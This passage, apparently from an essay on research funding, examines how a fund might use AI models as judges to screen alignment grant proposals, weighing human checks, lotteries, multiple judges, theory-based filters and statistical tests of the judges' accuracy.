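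The "la Caixa" trial shows how this design is likely to fail: the judge rates a strong but unusual proposal as weak, and the people who check its rejections agree. Evaluators told the Foundation that knowing a proposal had been flagged might prejudice them, and suggested withholding that information. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues object that evaluators would then have to review each proposal properly, which would defeat the purpose. A fund could instead mix a few proposals that the judge rated highly in with the rejections, without saying which, and see how many the checkers reject. If they reject many, their agreement with the judge is little evidence that the proposals it rejected are weak.

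The people also need a good way to combine their opinions. In the Delphi method, experts who may never meet give their scores and reasons anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary, and the experts revise their scores, usually over two or more rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Each expert studies the case and scores it privately. The group then sees all the scores and discusses the differences, and each expert privately scores the case again. The facilitator averages the second set of scores.

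Private final scores would have helped the NIH panel in which three reviewers worsened their scores as soon as the chair spoke. Both methods are most useful when reviewers know different things, for example when only one of them has heard of a failed earlier attempt. They do little to resolve disagreements about priorities, which were common among the safety researchers who discussed proposals for TASTE. A group that shares a mistaken belief will become more confident in it. Both methods also take time, so a fund might reserve them for the ten or fifteen proposals nearest the funding line.

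#### AI removal, then a lottery

If the judge can still rank the surviving proposals, even roughly, drawing ten at random from 50 discards more than half of the information in its ranking. A compromise is to fund the judge's top five and draw the other five at random from the next 25. By the same arithmetic, the average quality is then 0.30 with the weak judge and 0.76 with the moderate one, about 13% less than under a strict ranking. Proposals ranked sixth to thirtieth each have a one-in-five chance of being funded.

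Some funders already use lotteries. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications that assessors consider good enough to fund. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used lotteries more narrowly, only to choose between proposals near the funding line that its evaluators can't separate. UKRI's *Position statement* says it is exploring partial randomisation. These schemes show that a lottery is practical for a serious funder. To learn whether a lottery leads to worse research, a funder would have to run a draw and a full panel on comparable proposals and follow the results.

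The "la Caixa" evaluators proposed a lottery after the AI screen, arguing that it would be cheaper and fair. The Foundation refused because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, and a lottery would fund some of them. It also rejected a lottery after peer review because it values its interviews. In its 2020 round, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews. The Foundation takes this as a sign that interviews matter, but it could equally mean that one or both stages are noisy, which would support using a lottery.

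A lottery also rewards teams for submitting more proposals. If a proposal only has to be good enough to enter, a team that submits five adequate ones gets five chances to win, and language models make adequate proposals easy to produce. A fund that uses a lottery would need to limit applications, as NIH does.

#### Several judges and reserved places

The last design assumes that the judges differ in useful ways, which isn't guaranteed even when they come from different companies. Judges fitted to individual reviewers might differ more. Running three judges instead of one costs little. The main drawback is that reserving two of the ten places lowers quality, from 0.45 to 0.38 with weak judges and from 1.05 to 0.89 with moderate ones, compared with funding the ten proposals with the highest average scores.

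If value and errors are normally distributed, reserving places for proposals the judges disagree about only lowers the expected value of what gets funded, because disagreement then gives no information about a proposal's value beyond its average score. The argument for reserved places depends on a few proposals being worth far more than the rest. A proposal that one judge ranks second and another ranks eightieth may either fail completely or change the field, and a fund might accept several failures to get one such success. More often, perhaps, one judge has misread the proposal. A fund can filter out some of this noise by running each judge several times and counting only disagreements that persist, then having people read the ten or so most disputed proposals before choosing two.

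### Filters from theory

In all four designs, the filter is somebody's or something's opinion of a text. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and several colleagues proposed a different kind of filter when they launched Sequent, a nonprofit for alignment research. They argue that theory gives researchers a better way to decide which directions of automated research are promising, and write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". (Irving announced two weeks later that Sequent would become Resolution, because a start-up already had the name.)

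Debate between AI systems, a method alignment researchers hope to develop, is an example of how theory could filter ideas before experiments. A theorist might prove that two debating models have a stable pair of strategies under which the debate is safe. But the method is useless if ordinary training never leads models to those strategies, and researchers might be able to use learning theory to find this out before spending a year on experiments. They would then have two filters, mathematical analysis and experiments, that fail in different ways, and an idea would have to pass both.

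Irving and colleagues say their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof won't bring full confidence. The work also depends on judging which theorems are worth proving, and they think current models are clearly worse at this than the best human researchers. They therefore plan to organise the work around people's research taste, and they aren't confident that automation will succeed in time.

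A theoretical argument would give an AI judge something definite to check, but many alignment proposals don't contain one. A researcher who wants to find out whether an honesty test still works may not need a theorem, and a fund that required one would push applicants to add mathematics for show. Judging proposals by their theoretical arguments seems best suited to comparing theoretical proposals with one another.

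Resolution may soon face these choices as a funder. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.

### Finding out whether the judge is any good

A fund that follows up only on its grants will never learn what happened to the proposals its judge rejected. Retraining can make this worse. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to retrain their models using proposals removed by the AI screen as examples of the bottom class, although nobody has fully reviewed those proposals. The evaluators' approval offers some protection, but if they tend to go along with the models, the models will be trained partly on their own errors.

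To test the judge properly, the fund should record the judge's scores, the exact model and the instructions before making any decisions. It should then fund a few rejected proposals at random. Some years later, people who know neither the scores nor which grants were random should assess what each project achieved.

#### How many random grants it takes

For two groups of equal size, a standard rule gives the number of grants needed in each:

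n ≈ 16 ÷ d².

Here d is the difference between the groups' average assessments, in standard deviations. With this many grants, the fund has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The weak judge's ten picks average 0.35 standard deviations above the pool's mean and the 90 rejected proposals average 0.04 below it, so the true difference is 0.39. The assessors will make errors too. If real differences account for half of the variance in their scores, the measured difference shrinks to 0.39 × √0.5 = 0.28, and the fund needs about 200 grants in each group. For the moderate judge, the measured difference is 0.69, so about 33 grants in each group are enough.

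No fund with ten grants would give half of them away at random. If it awarded two per round that way, the test would take about ten rounds for the moderate judge and about 60 for the weak one. Testing the weak judge would therefore use about 120 random grants, which would cost £24 million at £200,000 each. The whole Alignment Project was a £30 million programme, according to Sequent.

Even ten rounds is too long when developers replace their models every few months. The fund could run a new judge on the old proposals, but the new model's training data may include the results. A small test will probably also miss the most important error, which is rejecting an outstanding proposal. If one of the 90 rejected proposals is outstanding and the fund picks two of them at random, it will pick that one about once in 45 rounds.

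#### Cheaper tests

The fund can find some of the judge's mistakes sooner by sending a random sample of rejected proposals to full human review, which takes days instead of years. This catches obvious mistakes, but it still tests the judge against human opinion rather than research results. For proposals that involve short computational experiments, AI agents could carry out a sample of the rejected ones at a small fraction of the price of a grant. That would give results for empirical work but not for conceptual work, so the fund might end up trusting the judge most on research where wrong choices are already easiest to notice.

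A partial lottery can provide some evidence of whether the judge's scores predict results, without any extra grants. The fund can record the scores, ignore them in the draw, and later check whether the winners with higher scores did better. This comparison would need many grants, because it covers only proposals that passed the screen, and these vary less than the full pool.

Several funds could also pool their records, which would help a small field collect enough of them. The simplest way to make the records comparable would be for every fund to use the same judge, but then all the funds would share its blind spots.
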